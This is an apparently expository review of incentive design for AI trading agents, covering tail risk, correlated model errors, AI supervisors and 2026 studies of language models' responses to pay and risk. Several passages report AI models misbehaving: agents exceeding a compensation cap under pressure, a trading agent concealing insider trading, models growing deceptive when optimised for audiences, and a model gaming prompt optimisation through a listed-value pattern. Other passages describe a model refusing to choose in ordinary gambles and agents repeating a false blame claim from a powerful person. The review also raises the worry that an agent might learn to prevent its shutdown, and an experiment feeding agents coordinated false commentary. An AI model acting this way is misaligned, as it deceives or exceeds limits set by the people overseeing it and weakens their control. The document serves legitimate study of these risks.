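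If the owner keeps the ten best agents after one year, all ten will probably be long shots, since about 25 of those will have gained $95. If she instead waits ten years and drops any agent that has a losing year, the long shots will be gone, but about 150 of the 250 tail sellers will remain, each with total earnings of $100. The safe agents will have earned $50 and the variable honest ones will have averaged $50, so almost every agent at the top of her list will be a tail seller.

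She could also cap the score she uses for ranking. If gains above $10 don't count, about 388 agents tie for first place after one year: 25 long shots, 125 honest agents and 238 tail sellers. If she picks one at random, she gets a tail seller 61% of the time. As with a bonus, the cap removes most of the long shots' advantage but leaves the tail sellers' advantage in place.

Foster and Young's mimics make selection harder still, because they can copy the record of a skilled agent. Suppose 1,000 unskilled mimics and 50 skilled agents all aim to beat their benchmark by 10% a year. Each mimic has about a 39% chance of surviving ten years, so about 386 mimics and all 50 skilled agents remain. The skilled agents' share has risen from 4.8% to 11.5%. But all 436 records are identical, so the owner can't improve her odds by comparing them, and she is still nearly eight times as likely to pick a mimic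 as a skilled agent. It would take about 31 years for half the survivors to be skilled, even if the skilled agents never had a bad year.

### When agents fail together

The average of 386 survivors is a typical outcome only if the mimics take different risks. If they all sell the same puts on the same index, there is about a 39% chance that all 1,000 survive the decade and a 61% chance that none do. Until a crash comes, selection removes no agents, and the skilled ones remain 4.8% of the total. After the crash, the owner can tell which agents were skilled, but every mimic has already lost its fund.

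Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, provide evidence that language models could behave alike in this way. They gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' opinions. They worked out how strongly each model's trades responded to the price gap, then measured whether the parts of the trades that this response didn't explain moved together across models.

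The models did agree with each other, and more capable models agreed more closely. The average capability of two models explained roughly half of the variation in how closely they agreed. Whether both came from the same company made no significant difference, so an owner can't count on independent opinions from using one model from OpenAI and another from Anthropic.

Ross and colleagues describe the consequence with a formula. If each agent's trades contain an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have an average correlation of ρ, then the average error of N agents has a variance of

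(1 − ρ) · σ² / N + ρ · σ².

The first term shrinks as the owner adds agents, but the second doesn't. In their data, a single model's variance was 0.021, and adding more models could not reduce it below 0.010. So even an unlimited number of such agents would reduce variance only about as much as two independent ones.

These numbers warrant caution because the 21 pairs come from only seven models, most of them small and cheap, so the pairs aren't 21 independent pieces of evidence. The formula also counts as error whatever part of a trade the price gap doesn't explain. Some of that could be a sensible response to analysts' opinions, in which case we would expect better models to agree.

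A second experiment simulated a market for one share, with copies of a single model trading alongside agents that traded at random. The price followed the share's true value more closely as language models made up more of the market. But the result reversed when every round included eight pieces of commentary with the false claim that the stated value was 25–30% too high. With only language models trading, the average gap between price and value was then five to seven times as large as with random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time. The commentary included instructions to use the lower estimate, so this part of the experiment tested how the agents handle a coordinated false story rather than ordinary bad news.

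Shared errors make it harder to judge agents by comparing them. Investors often compare a manager with his peers because this removes the luck that affects everyone. If all the peers underestimate the risk of the same crash, each looks normal before it and no worse than the rest afterwards. Voting has a similar weakness. In the design by Ang and colleagues, agents criticise and vote on one another's portfolios, but ten agents that overlook the same risk in put options will all approve the same dangerous portfolio.

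### How large a team should be

Ray's model of AI teams suggests adjusting the number of agents rather than their pay. Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, considers a designer who can see only a noisy measure of the whole team's output. Each agent receives a fixed amount plus a share b of that measure. The variance of the noise is G(n) · σ², where n is the number of agents and G grows faster than n. For a team of a given size, the best share is

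b = q / (1 + r · c · G(n) · σ²),

where q is the value of a unit of output, r is the agents' risk aversion and c reflects the cost of their effort. More noise makes pay riskier for the agents, so the designer ties it less closely to results.

Suppose G(n) is n², q is 1 and r · c · σ² is 0.01. The best team has ten agents, and each receives half of every extra unit of output. If the variance of the noise quadruples, the best share falls to a fifth if the designer keeps all ten agents, but stays at a half if she cuts the team to five. Ray proves that when the designer adjusts the team size, the share stays the same whenever G is a power of n, and otherwise changes less than it would with a team of fixed size.

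Correlated errors are one reason noise could grow faster than the team. If we put Ross and colleagues' formula into Ray's model and keep r · c · σ² at 0.01, the best team size falls from about 32 agents when the correlation is 0.1 to about 14 when it is 0.48, the value that Ross and colleagues' variances imply.

But Ray's model doesn't cover hidden risk. The noise follows a normal distribution and the agents choose only how hard to work, so they can't accept a small chance of a large loss in return for steady gains. His agents also dislike variable pay, which he justifies by arguing that very low payoffs could use up an agent's budget and shut it down. Jarne Ornia and colleagues showed that a small budget can instead make an agent gamble.

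The assumption matters most for the supervisor that Ray adds to the team. The supervisor is another AI agent that is also paid a share of the measured output and can spend resources to make the measurement more accurate. It spends them only because accuracy makes its own pay steadier. In Ray's formula, its spending on monitoring is proportional to the square root of its risk aversion, so a supervisor trained to maximise its average reward would spend nothing. A designer who wants such an agent to look for hidden risks would have to reward it directly for finding them, for example by planting disguised put sales in the team's accounts and scoring how many it catches.

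## How language models respond to stated pay and to risk

In Ray's model, an AI supervisor neglects its monitoring if its pay drives its choices and it doesn't mind risk. In 2026, several researchers tested both conditions on language models by describing a payoff in the prompt and recording what the model chose. Few of them trained a model on that payoff, so most of their results concern pay that existed only in the prompt.

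### Paying for effort that helps someone else

In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) tested whether a model will do costly work that mainly benefits another agent. Two agents each pick from a list of options, one of which is secretly unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. An agent can either answer an easy question worth 0.35 points or pay a fee to look up its partner's unsafe option and post an anonymous warning. If both agents end up with the best safe option, they divide one point between them.

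In the simplest version, a script plays the partner and a lookup guarantees success. Looking up the hazard then pays the agent more than answering its own question only if

agent's share of the point > 0.35 + fee.

With a fee of 0.10, the agent needs a share of more than 45% to gain from the lookup. A selfish agent with a 40% share leaves its partner in danger, even though the lookup would produce one point at a total cost of 0.45.

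Five models each made 3,015 of these decisions, at nine different fees. Three followed the formula closely. The share at which they began looking up hazards differed from the predicted share by an average of 0.013 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8. Sol never looked up the hazard when doing so would lose it 0.05 points, and always did when it would gain 0.05 points.

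Claude Fable 5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 chose the lookup more than half the time at every share and fee. Fable chose it in 97.9% of the cases where doing so lost it points, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In some explanations, it acknowledged the loss and put its partner's safety first.

Opus 4.8's behaviour near the break-even point is a poor guide to its behaviour at larger losses. It chose the lookup in only 14.8% of the cases where doing so lost it 0.05 points, but in 46.3% of all the cases where doing so lost it points, so it must have helped more often at some larger losses.

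Fable also behaved very differently when its partner was not scripted. It looked up the hazard 55.6% of the time when this was free, and 5.6% of the time when the fee was 0.15. An investor who saw only the scripted test would have thought that Fable hardly responded to its own costs.

All of this pay was only described in text. Malenfant then used the score to change the agents through GEPA, a method in which a model reviews its own scored attempts and rewrites its instructions. Muse's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its use of lookups fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The unsafe option always had the highest listed value, and Muse was using this pattern instead of lookups. When Malenfant changed the pattern, Muse's success fell to 12.5% and then to zero.

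A trading agent that improves its own prompt from its past results could go wrong in the same way, because the rule "sell puts" will have a perfect record if those results include no crash.

Malenfant's remedy replays each case with the same visible text but a different hidden hazard, and credits a lookup only for what it adds to the result. Agents developed this way kept using lookups when the pattern changed, though the smaller open-weight models often failed to act on the warnings they received. The equivalent for trading would be pairs of markets that look identical until one crashes. Malenfant also trained some models' weights, but to imitate scripted play and produce well-formed reasoning rather than to maximize the game's payoffs. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when a developer trains a model directly on its pay.

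### A share of the results

A related problem is that an AI service can use a cheaper model without telling the customer. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study a contractor that chooses between two language models and decides how many tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) to use on each question. The customer sees only how accurate the answers are and pays the contractor a fixed share of their value.

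Accuracy rises with the number of tokens x towards a ceiling M:

accuracy = M · (1 − e^(−kx)),

where k measures how quickly extra tokens help. The contractor keeps spending until another token would cost more than its share of the improvement. If a token costs c, the contractor does no work at all for a share below c/(M · k). When only one model is available, the customer's best offer is the square root of that minimum share, a result much like Carroll's formula.

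When the contractor can choose between two models, the customer may have to offer a larger share. Sreenivas and Larson measured these curves for two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 on mathematics problems. They calculate that the contractor should switch from the smaller model to the larger one when its share reaches 36.7%. On their fitted curves, the switch raises accuracy from about 47% to about 70%. After paying the contractor, the customer keeps the equivalent of about 45 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 37 at best from the smaller model. An offer of 35% would leave the customer with only about 31, because the contractor would still use the smaller model.

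The contractor in the main experiment is a bandit algorithm, not a language model. A bandit algorithm is a simple program that tries different options and keeps track of which earned most. Its pay did enter its training, over 2,000 rounds, and it learned to switch at a share of 40.9%. In most of the other pairings, it also came within 10–15% of the predicted share.

Sreenivas and Larson then gave the contractor's job to three language models: Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 35B and DeepSeek R1 70B. Each received the contract and a profit objective in its prompt, along with a log of its last 20 decisions and the resulting earnings. All three chose the stronger model more often as their share rose. However, Qwen and DeepSeek often chose it when their share was too low to justify the cost, and all three used fewer tokens than would have been most profitable.

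These results support using linear pay to motivate effort. They don't test Barron and colleagues' argument for it, that it removes the temptation to gamble, because the contractor here cannot gamble and Sreenivas and Larson compare linear contracts only with one another.

### A bonus that exists only in words

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) tested whether a stated bonus affects ordinary office work. The experiment ran two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and the more expensive Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 60 tasks, such as finding a 90-minute slot that suits several calendars. In half of the 240 runs, the prompt added that the agent's bonus and continued employment depended on demonstrating success.

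The message had no detectable effect. When DeepSeek did all the tasks, it succeeded 90.0% of the time without the message and 86.7% with it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.62).

Su also gave the agent more resources, sending the more valuable tasks to Kimi with a larger token budget and letting the agent retry any task that failed a check. Every run then succeeded, at 4.8 times the cost. At that price, the extra resources paid for themselves only if the cheap model would have succeeded less than 21% of the time.

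Su concludes that an incentive has to change what an agent can spend or do, but this experiment is weak evidence for that. The agent received the extra resources before it started work, regardless of what it had done earlier, and 45 of the 60 tasks went to a different model. The result shows that a stronger model with a second chance does better, not that a model works harder to earn resources. Su's larger simulation can't settle the question either, because Su assumed how the simulated agent responds to pay.

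The finding about words is also limited because most of the tasks were so easy that DeepSeek had almost no room to improve. Only 15 scheduling tasks were hard enough to show an effect, and none of the tasks offered a choice between a safe and a risky method. A promised bonus might change which trade a model picks even if it doesn't improve the model's ability to read calendars. Malenfant's results make that plausible, since three of the five models changed their choices sharply when the listed payoffs changed.

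### How cautious the models are

A model's attitude to risk matters as much as its response to pay. The broadest measurements of this attitude come from *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, November 2026), a study by the research organisation Rethink Priorities.

In the basic test, a model chooses between a sure amount and a gamble with an even chance of 20 game tokens or nothing. The sure amount varies from 5 to 15 tokens, and the model faces each choice 50 times. The amount at which it switches from the gamble to the sure amount is its *certainty equivalent*. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, so a lower certainty equivalent means the model accepts fewer tokens on average in exchange for certainty. A risk-neutral model scores about 9.5 rather than 10, because the offers rise in whole tokens and it takes the sure amount when that equals the gamble's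 average.

OpenAI's full-size models have moved steadily towards risk neutrality. The certainty equivalent was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The smaller versions changed less steadily. GPT-4.1 mini reached 10.02, which is slightly risk-seeking, and GPT-5.4 nano fell to 7.06. By GPT-5.6, all the sizes were within half a token of neutral.

Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are neutral because they calculate the average payoff and act on it. Older models could usually do the calculation too, but they more often chose differently because of the details of the situation. Among answers that followed the average, the share that ignored the scenario entirely rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. This evidence comes from the models' written explanations, which may not reflect how they reached their choices.

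The models become more risk-averse as the sums grow. In another test, the gamble paid either half or one and a half times its average payout, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10 but gave up about 8% of the average payout for a guaranteed amount at $10 million. Over the same range, the share given up rose from about 5% to 15% for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5.

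For comparison, the square-root manager described earlier would give up about 7% in this gamble if he had no other money, and someone who valued money by its logarithm would give up 13%. At the top of the range, these models are roughly as cautious as the people in economics textbooks. They would probably be less cautious with the smaller sums in an ordinary customer's brokerage account, and a trial with $1,000 is a poor guide to how the same model would manage $10 million.

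### Two exceptions from Anthropic

Most current models stayed close to risk-neutral when Mikaelson and colleagues replaced the abstract gambles with realistic decisions. Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the thirteen scenarios, including several about an AI's own autonomy or influence.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also cautious in one scenario, where the model plays the manager of a teachers' pension fund. It chooses between a fund with a guaranteed return and one with an equal chance of earning either 12% a year or 2% a year for a decade. In one run, Opus 5 chose a guaranteed 6%. Its stated reasons were that the pensions were fixed promises and that a shortfall would hurt people who had not agreed to the risk.

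That is very cautious. An investor who valued wealth by its logarithm would have taken the gamble, because she would treat it as equivalent to a certain 6.9% a year. Because returns compound, an investor who cared only about the average final value would have given up the gamble only for a certain return of about 8.0% or more. A model that aims for the highest average wealth but simply averages 12% and 2% would get 7%, and would wrongly accept a certain 7.5%.

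Opus 5 is less stable than its rivals according to Mikaelson and colleagues' own figures, although they call it "substantially more stable". Larger numbers in the table mean less stability. The first column gives the standard deviation of each model's certainty equivalent over repeated runs, and the others show how far the certainty equivalent moved when the experimenters changed a detail that shouldn't matter.

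| Model | Repeated runs | Order of the options | Offers shown together or separately | Answer format |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.950 | 1.459 | 0.431 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0.185 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 | 0.022 |

Showing the offers one at a time instead of together moved Opus 5's certainty equivalent by about 1.5 tokens, on a gamble worth 10. An investor who chose Opus 5 for its caution would get less caution under some prompts than others.

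When a scenario stated a definite consequence of a bad result, such as regulators seizing a bank, rewording it barely changed the models' cautious choices. Rewording changed their choices several times as much when the scenario left them to judge whether a low number mattered. In some of those scenarios, most of the change came from adding that the goal was to maximise the number. An owner who wants a careful agent might therefore do better to write "I can't pay my rent if this account falls below $2,000" than to ask it to be prudent. The comparison rests on only a few scenarios, so the owner should test the instruction first.

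Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to choose, and Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. It refused to choose in every gamble over its own tokens, even when the tokens had no further consequence, and in 69% of gambles on behalf of a person. Opus 5 refused none of 17,750 requests. On a question about AI autonomy, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first.

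Mikaelson and colleagues call this extreme risk aversion but also suspect that a safety filter was reacting to the wording. The filter explanation fits better, since a risk-averse model would have taken the sure amount. In a live account, refusing to decide isn't necessarily safe, because if an agent has sold put options and then refuses to discuss them, the position stays open.

### Whose money it is, and whether it seems real

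Some models take less risk for a person than for themselves or another AI. Mikaelson and colleagues changed only the stated beneficiary of a gamble, and the table gives the certainty equivalents for each beneficiary.

| Model | Itself | A person | Another AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
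| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

Like Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-8B showed no meaningful difference between beneficiaries. In a system like the one Ang and colleagues describe, most agents take their instructions from other agents. If those instructions never mention the clients, a model that does respond to the beneficiary, such as Opus 5 or Kimi K3, might take more risk with the clients' savings than if it dealt with the clients directly.

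The experimenters couldn't give the models real stakes, so they described some instead. They told the models that the final number of tokens would determine how many extra processor cores an AI received, how strongly its later answers would be steered towards helpfulness, or how much money a person got, at $10 a token. Eight of the nine models responded to at least one of these stakes, and GPT-5.6 Sol responded to none. Of the 20 statistically reliable shifts, 18 were towards caution. Changing the stake from the model's own meaningless tokens to a person's money lowered the certainty equivalent by 1.42 tokens for Kimi K3, 1.20 for Opus 5 and 0.27 for Sonnet 5.

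People also tend to become more cautious when experimenters replace imaginary money with real money. The models' shift looks similar, but they were responding only to a description of pay, since nobody received any cores, steering or dollars. We can't infer from this whether a model would behave differently again if it knew that a trade was live.

### What a contract loses without caution

Many pay schemes for fund managers work only because the managers dislike risk. Suppose a manager earns 20% of any profit on a $100,000 account. He can make the account a certain $5,000, or take a bet with an even chance of gaining $12,000 or losing $2,000. Both average $5,000. His fee is $1,000 from the first option, and an even chance of $2,400 or nothing from the second.

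GPT-4.1 accepted a guaranteed 7.57 tokens, about 38% of the prize, in place of an even chance of 20. The guaranteed fee here is 42% of the prize, so an agent with the same attitude to risk would take the safe profit. A risk-neutral agent would toss the coin, because its average fee from the toss is $1,200, more than the guaranteed fee. The investor's average gain after the fee would then fall from $4,000 to $3,800, and half the time she would lose $2,000. The same contract is therefore safe with the older model but not with the newer one, provided that each treats the fee as its own payoff.

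Caution was never a strong check on gambling. In the original coin toss between a gain of $25,000 and a loss of $15,000, the guaranteed fee was only 20% of the prize, so even an agent as cautious as GPT-4.1 would have gambled. But some remedies, such as making a manager invest his own money, work only if the manager is cautious.

The benchmark can't show how these models would treat tail selling, because every gamble had even odds. A model could be risk-neutral about coin tosses and still ignore or exaggerate a 1% chance of ruin. People often misjudge small probabilities, and Mikaelson and colleagues list rare, extreme outcomes among the cases that still need testing. They also cite evidence that models' stated preferences are only weakly related to their behavior as agents.

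### Targets that compete with an unenforced limit

An agent's risk attitude, as measured in a low-pressure test, may change when the agent is given a demanding target. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a customer service department in which an opportunistic customer contacts five agents in turn. Each agent may pay compensation up to its own limit, and a finance agent reviews larger requests. Company policy also caps the total for one customer at $40 a quarter. The agents could look up the policy and the customer's payment history, but the system did not block payments that exceeded the cap.

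The total exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs. All ten models that Ma and colleagues tested exceeded it at least once. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol each did so in two of six runs, and Kimi K2.6, Qwen 3.5 and Mistral Large 3 did so in all six. When the experimenters increased the pressure to perform, the agents made larger payments and checked the history less often.

The pressure existed only in words, like the bonus in Su's experiment, but this time it changed the agents' behaviour. One possible reason is that these agents had to choose between pleasing the customer now and spending time on a check whose benefit nobody would notice. A satisfied customer looks the same in the record whether or not the agent checked. Trading agents that share an account could fail similarly if each kept its own trades small and none added up the total.

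Ma and colleagues repaired the workflow and tested the repair in 20 new runs, using only one model. All 20 runs stayed within the cap, but an automated audit flagged other concerns in nine.

Pressure to perform can also lead an agent to hide what it has done, as in an experiment cited by Ma and colleagues in which a simulated trading agent concealed insider trading. They also cite El and Zou, who optimised models to compete for audiences. The models won more sales, votes or engagement, but became more deceptive. The second result is especially relevant to pay because success with the audience shaped the models themselves and was not just mentioned in a prompt.

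### Where models differ from human managers

A human manager's caution comes partly from needing money. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that a language model can't currently use money to obtain resources for itself, so losing it may have little effect on the model. Its caution with money may be copied from what people have written about investing. That would make its caution easier to change than a person's. A developer can remove it with more training, and a customer can do so with a one-sentence instruction, without changing anyone's wealth.

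It is less clear whether career concerns affect AI agents. In Yin and Zhang's study, hedge fund managers took less risk when they had future fees to protect, but in Su's experiment, the threat to an agent's "continued employment" had no measurable effect. Models do sometimes defer to people with power over them, though. In another of Ma and colleagues' simulations, someone wrongly blamed a supplier for a technical failure, and an agent had to report the cause. The agent repeated the false claim in 1.7% of runs when it came from an intern and in 20.0% when it came from a vice-president with power over the agent. A follow-up with 48 runs suggested that the power mattered more than the title, but the difference was not statistically significant.

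A developer could try to give an agent something like a career by training it to value staying in operation. Su warns that this would also make being shut down a loss for the agent, and that a capable agent might learn to prevent shutdown. If the agent controls an account, that could be a worse problem than the one the training was meant to solve.

*Loss aversion* is the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. People show it most strongly when they have to give up something certain to take a gamble. The Rethink Priorities gambles can't be used to detect it in models, because the worst result in the basic test was zero and the dollar gambles always paid something. This gap is important because we can't infer from gambles without losses whether a model would take more risk below a high-water mark, as the hedge fund managers studied by de Figueiredo and colleagues did.

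People's choices also depend on the wording of the question, often more than the choices of Sol, Gemini or Grok did in the stability tests. The models differ from people more in how repeatable their choices are. As a sure offer rises, a person becomes gradually more likely to accept it, and two people will usually switch at different points, whereas most of the frontier models went from always gambling to never gambling within a single step. In Malenfant's experiment, Sol went from never helping its partner to always helping when the payoff for helping changed by a tenth of a point.

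This makes models easier to test than people, since a few dozen trials can find the point where a model switches. It also makes a badly designed fee more dangerous. If a firm pays its human managers slightly too much for taking risk, only some of them will respond, but the same mistake with thousands of copies of one model may lead all of them to take the extra risk together. Ross and colleagues' work on shared errors suggests that using different models could offer less protection than one would hope.

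How much of agency theory applies to these agents depends on what counts as an incentive. Su gives three conditions for an incentive: the owner can set it and the agent can observe it, it depends on verified results, and it changes the agent's payoff or what the agent can do. A trading budget that grows with audited profits would meet these conditions, but a bonus that nobody will ever pay would not.

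That rule is sensible for motivating an agent, but too narrow for predicting what will influence one. Sol could not use its points in Malenfant's game for anything, yet it still followed them almost exactly, at its partner's expense. An owner who writes "you earn 20% of profits" to make an agent try harder may find that it takes more risk without trying harder.

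## Limits on positions and orders as a complement to pay

An owner who doesn't want to rely on a profit share can base pay on more than the profit, so that taking risk lowers the agent's pay before any loss occurs. Or she can block dangerous trades, whatever the agent would earn from them.

### Paying on the path as well as the profit

A fund that gains $5 in a year might rise 2 cents on each of 250 trading days, or it might swing by a dollar a day and happen to finish $5 up. To tell these apart, the investor can square each day's change and add up the squares. This sum, called the fund's *quadratic variation*, measures how much risk the fund has visibly taken.

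*Moral Hazard in Dynamic Risk Management* (Cvitanić, Possamaï and Touzi, 2015) works out how to use this sum in a contract. A manager divides a fund between two risky assets, and changing the mix he inherits takes effort. The investor watches the fund's value continuously but can't see the holdings. If the assets are equally volatile and move independently, $3 in the first and $4 in the second produce the same variation as $4 and $3. She can therefore tell how much risk he is taking but not which asset it comes from. In the paper's numerical example, the second asset earns two and a half times as much as the first, so the $3 and $4 mix earns 13% more on average than the reverse.

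When both sides have exponential utility, a form of risk aversion that doesn't change with wealth, the best contract they find is

pay = fixed amount + a · (change in the fund's value) + b · (quadratic variation).

An investor who leaves out the last term can lose much of the contract's value. A negative b reduces the manager's pay as variation increases. But if the manager starts with too little risk and finds it hard to add more, the investor does better with a positive b, which rewards variation.

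She gains even more from seeing the price of one of the assets. The way that price moves with the fund reveals how much of the asset he holds, and the fund's total variation then reveals the size of his other holding. With that information she can get the portfolio she would have chosen herself, at least if he follows her wishes whenever he is indifferent.

This model assumes that prices never jump, so it leaves out the risk that matters most here. Suppose a $100 fund gains 4 cents a day by selling options that insure against a crash, and nobody revalues them until they expire. Its variation over 250 days is 0.4, while an honest fund that moves by $1 a day has a variation of 250. A penalty on variation would cost the honest fund 625 times as much. If a crash takes $90 from the first fund, its variation jumps by 8,100, but an agent with limited liability can't pay the penalty. Valuing the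 options at market prices every day would help somewhat, because their prices rise when investors become nervous.

### A score that managers can't inflate

Managers can game popular performance measures even when trading is expensive, according to Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*. They derive an alternative that resembles a risk-averse investor's average utility over the fund's history. Maillard (2017), in *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk*, gives the formula:

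score = 1 / ((1 − γ) · Δt) · ln(average of [(1 + r) / (1 + r_f)]^(1 − γ)).

Here r is the fund's return in each period, r_f is the safe return, Δt is the length of a period in years, and γ is the investor's risk aversion. The score is the certain return above the safe rate that the investor would value as much as the fund's actual record. The fund-rating firm Morningstar uses a very similar measure with γ set to 3.

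The table shows the formula's scores for the earlier $100 fund, with γ at 3 and a safe return of zero. Each score is converted to an ordinary yearly return.

| Strategy | Average return | Equivalent certain return |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safe | 5% | 5.0% |
| Variable honest work | 5% | 4.6% |
| Long shot | 5% | −1.2% |
| Tail selling, true odds | 5% | −58% |
| Tail selling, no crash in the record | 10% | 10% |

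When calculated from the true odds, the measure ranks tail selling far below everything else. But the investor has only a track record, and 60% of tail sellers get through ten years without a crash. Each of them scores 10%, the best in the table. The tail sellers who do crash score so badly that the average for tail selling falls below that of safe work, but this doesn't protect an investor who is looking at a single lucky record.

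*Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* notes in its abstract that some performance measures resist manipulation, although no pay scheme does. Limited liability explains much of the difference. Such a measure can fall to minus infinity when a fund loses everything, but no contract can collect an unlimited penalty from a manager.

The measure also penalises milder tail risks only lightly. Maillard calculates how much it penalises negative skewness, which tail selling produces. For a fund with a monthly volatility of 6%, one extra unit of negative skewness raises the penalty for risk by only about 3%. Without the skewness, that penalty is about 0.54% a month, so two extra units lower the fund's measured performance by only about 0.4 percentage points a year. A manager could easily earn more than that by selling options. The penalty grows with higher volatility or a higher γ, but a tail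 seller's measured volatility is usually low.

### Why pay needs limits to work

Trading limits can also make ordinary performance pay more effective. *Portfolio Performance and Agency* (Dybvig, Farnsworth and Carpenter, 2009) studies a manager who can work harder to predict the market. Suppose his investor raises his share of profits from 10% to 20% to encourage more research. Without trading limits, he can halve his positions. A forecast that used to make the fund $10,000 now makes $5,000, and he still earns $1,000. He has no more reason to do research than before, and the investor makes less profit.

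Dybvig and colleagues conclude that the best contract has to specify both the manager's pay and the portfolios he may hold. If the investor can't see his forecasts, she also has to reward him for taking more risk when they are strong, or he will hold a cautious portfolio and still collect the fee.

That manager shrinks his positions because he dislikes risk. A risk-neutral agent would have no reason to shrink them and would be more likely to enlarge them. Either way, an agent that controls the size and type of its positions can undo much of what its pay was supposed to achieve.

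### Two fleets of trading agents

The largest public record of how agents use that freedom comes from DX Research Group, a company that built and ran two fleets of trading agents in 2026. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes both fleets. Barton and colleagues work for the company, so they have an interest in how the results look, but they also report that their agents lost money and that they retracted three earlier findings.

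| | First fleet | Second fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 26 February to 18 March | 8 June to 15 August, and continuing |
| Agents | 3,505 | 500–599 in total, about 100 active at once |
| Money | Users' own cryptocurrency | Mostly simulated accounts of $10,000, some real ones |
| Market | 12 memecoins | About 100 perpetual futures |
| Main model | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.7-plus |

A *perpetual future* is a contract that tracks an asset's price and never expires. Traders usually hold it with *leverage*, meaning the position is several times larger than the money they put up. At a leverage of 5, a trader who puts up $1,000 holds a $5,000 position, so a 20% move against her wipes out her stake. The exchange closes the position shortly before that happens, which is called a *liquidation*.

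Users of the second fleet set their agent's risk tolerance with a slider from 1 to 5. Each step up was associated with 0.425 more leverage. When users specified a leverage level in their written instructions, the agents followed it closely.

Market volatility had no visible effect on the agents' leverage. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by how volatile the market had been over the previous day. Median leverage was 5 in every group, although the most volatile markets moved 5.7 times as much as the calmest. If hourly price changes are independent, a typical day's move at that leverage amounts to about 8% of the stake in the calmest group and 43% in the most volatile. To keep risk constant, the agents would have had to cut their leverage from 5 to about 0.9 in the most volatile group. Their positions were somewhat larger in volatile markets, and the liquidation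 rate rose from 0.7% in the calmest group to 4.3% in the most volatile.

Of the 6,400 positions, 205 (3.2%) ended in liquidation, and these accounted for 74% of the gross loss. Agents that followed price trends and had their trading-frequency slider at the maximum had 128 of the 205 liquidations. These agents held about 11% of all positions, which implies that roughly 18% of their positions ended in liquidation, compared with 1.4% of the rest. Trend-following agents with a lower frequency setting had 411 positions and no liquidations.

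An owner who knew what to look for could have spotted that combination in her agent's settings before the agent lost any money. She would have learned less from its first few trades, because even in the worst group more than 80% of positions were not liquidated.

### Instructions and mechanical limits

Barton and colleagues tried to make the agents more careful by having them work out how far the price could move before liquidation. Agents stated this distance in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, but their positions were no smaller. Those that stated it were liquidated more often, 5.8% of the time compared with 1.2%. Barton and colleagues suggest that agents already planning aggressive trades may have been more likely to state it, so the difference doesn't show that the calculation caused harm.

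Their earlier paper, *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026), gives a more direct example of how written limits can backfire. Before launching the first fleet, the team tested a prompt with minimum rates of inactivity for each level of the trading slider. The team meant the numbers as loose guidance, but the model treated them as targets. Agents on the highest activity setting traded in 8.3% of turns, compared with 10.7% for agents on the middle setting. Some agents also treated permission to "allocate up to 33%" as an instruction to hold a third of the portfolio in each token. A limit written into a prompt can therefore increase the risk it was supposed to contain. This evidence is stronger than most of the production record because the team compared prompts on the same replayed scenarios.

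In the second fleet, Barton and colleagues found that a fixed *bracket*, which closes a position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain, outperformed the agents' own exits by an average of 0.39% per position. About 60% of the improvement came from the 205 positions that had ended in liquidation. Eleven of the 16 exit rules they examined produced a reliable improvement, but even the best lost about 0.1% per position.

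That result may overstate the bracket's benefit. The simulation fills every order at the current price, whereas a real stop order can trade well below its trigger when the market falls suddenly. The simulation also liquidates positions later than the real exchange would, so real losses from liquidation could be larger. A bracket also has to be in place to work, and during one 48-hour period a technical limit left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective orders. Barton and colleagues recommend sending the trade and its protection as a single order, so that one can't go through without the other.

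Barton and colleagues also tested whether software could recognise a dangerous position before it failed. A small language model read each order together with the market information the agent had seen. The 10% of positions it rated riskiest included 71 of the 205 liquidations, compared with 57 for a method using 25 ordinary measurements. Only about one in nine of the positions the model flagged was liquidated, and the model added nothing until it could read the order itself. They call the finding provisional, but it suggests that inspecting the order is more useful than judging only whether the situation looks dangerous.

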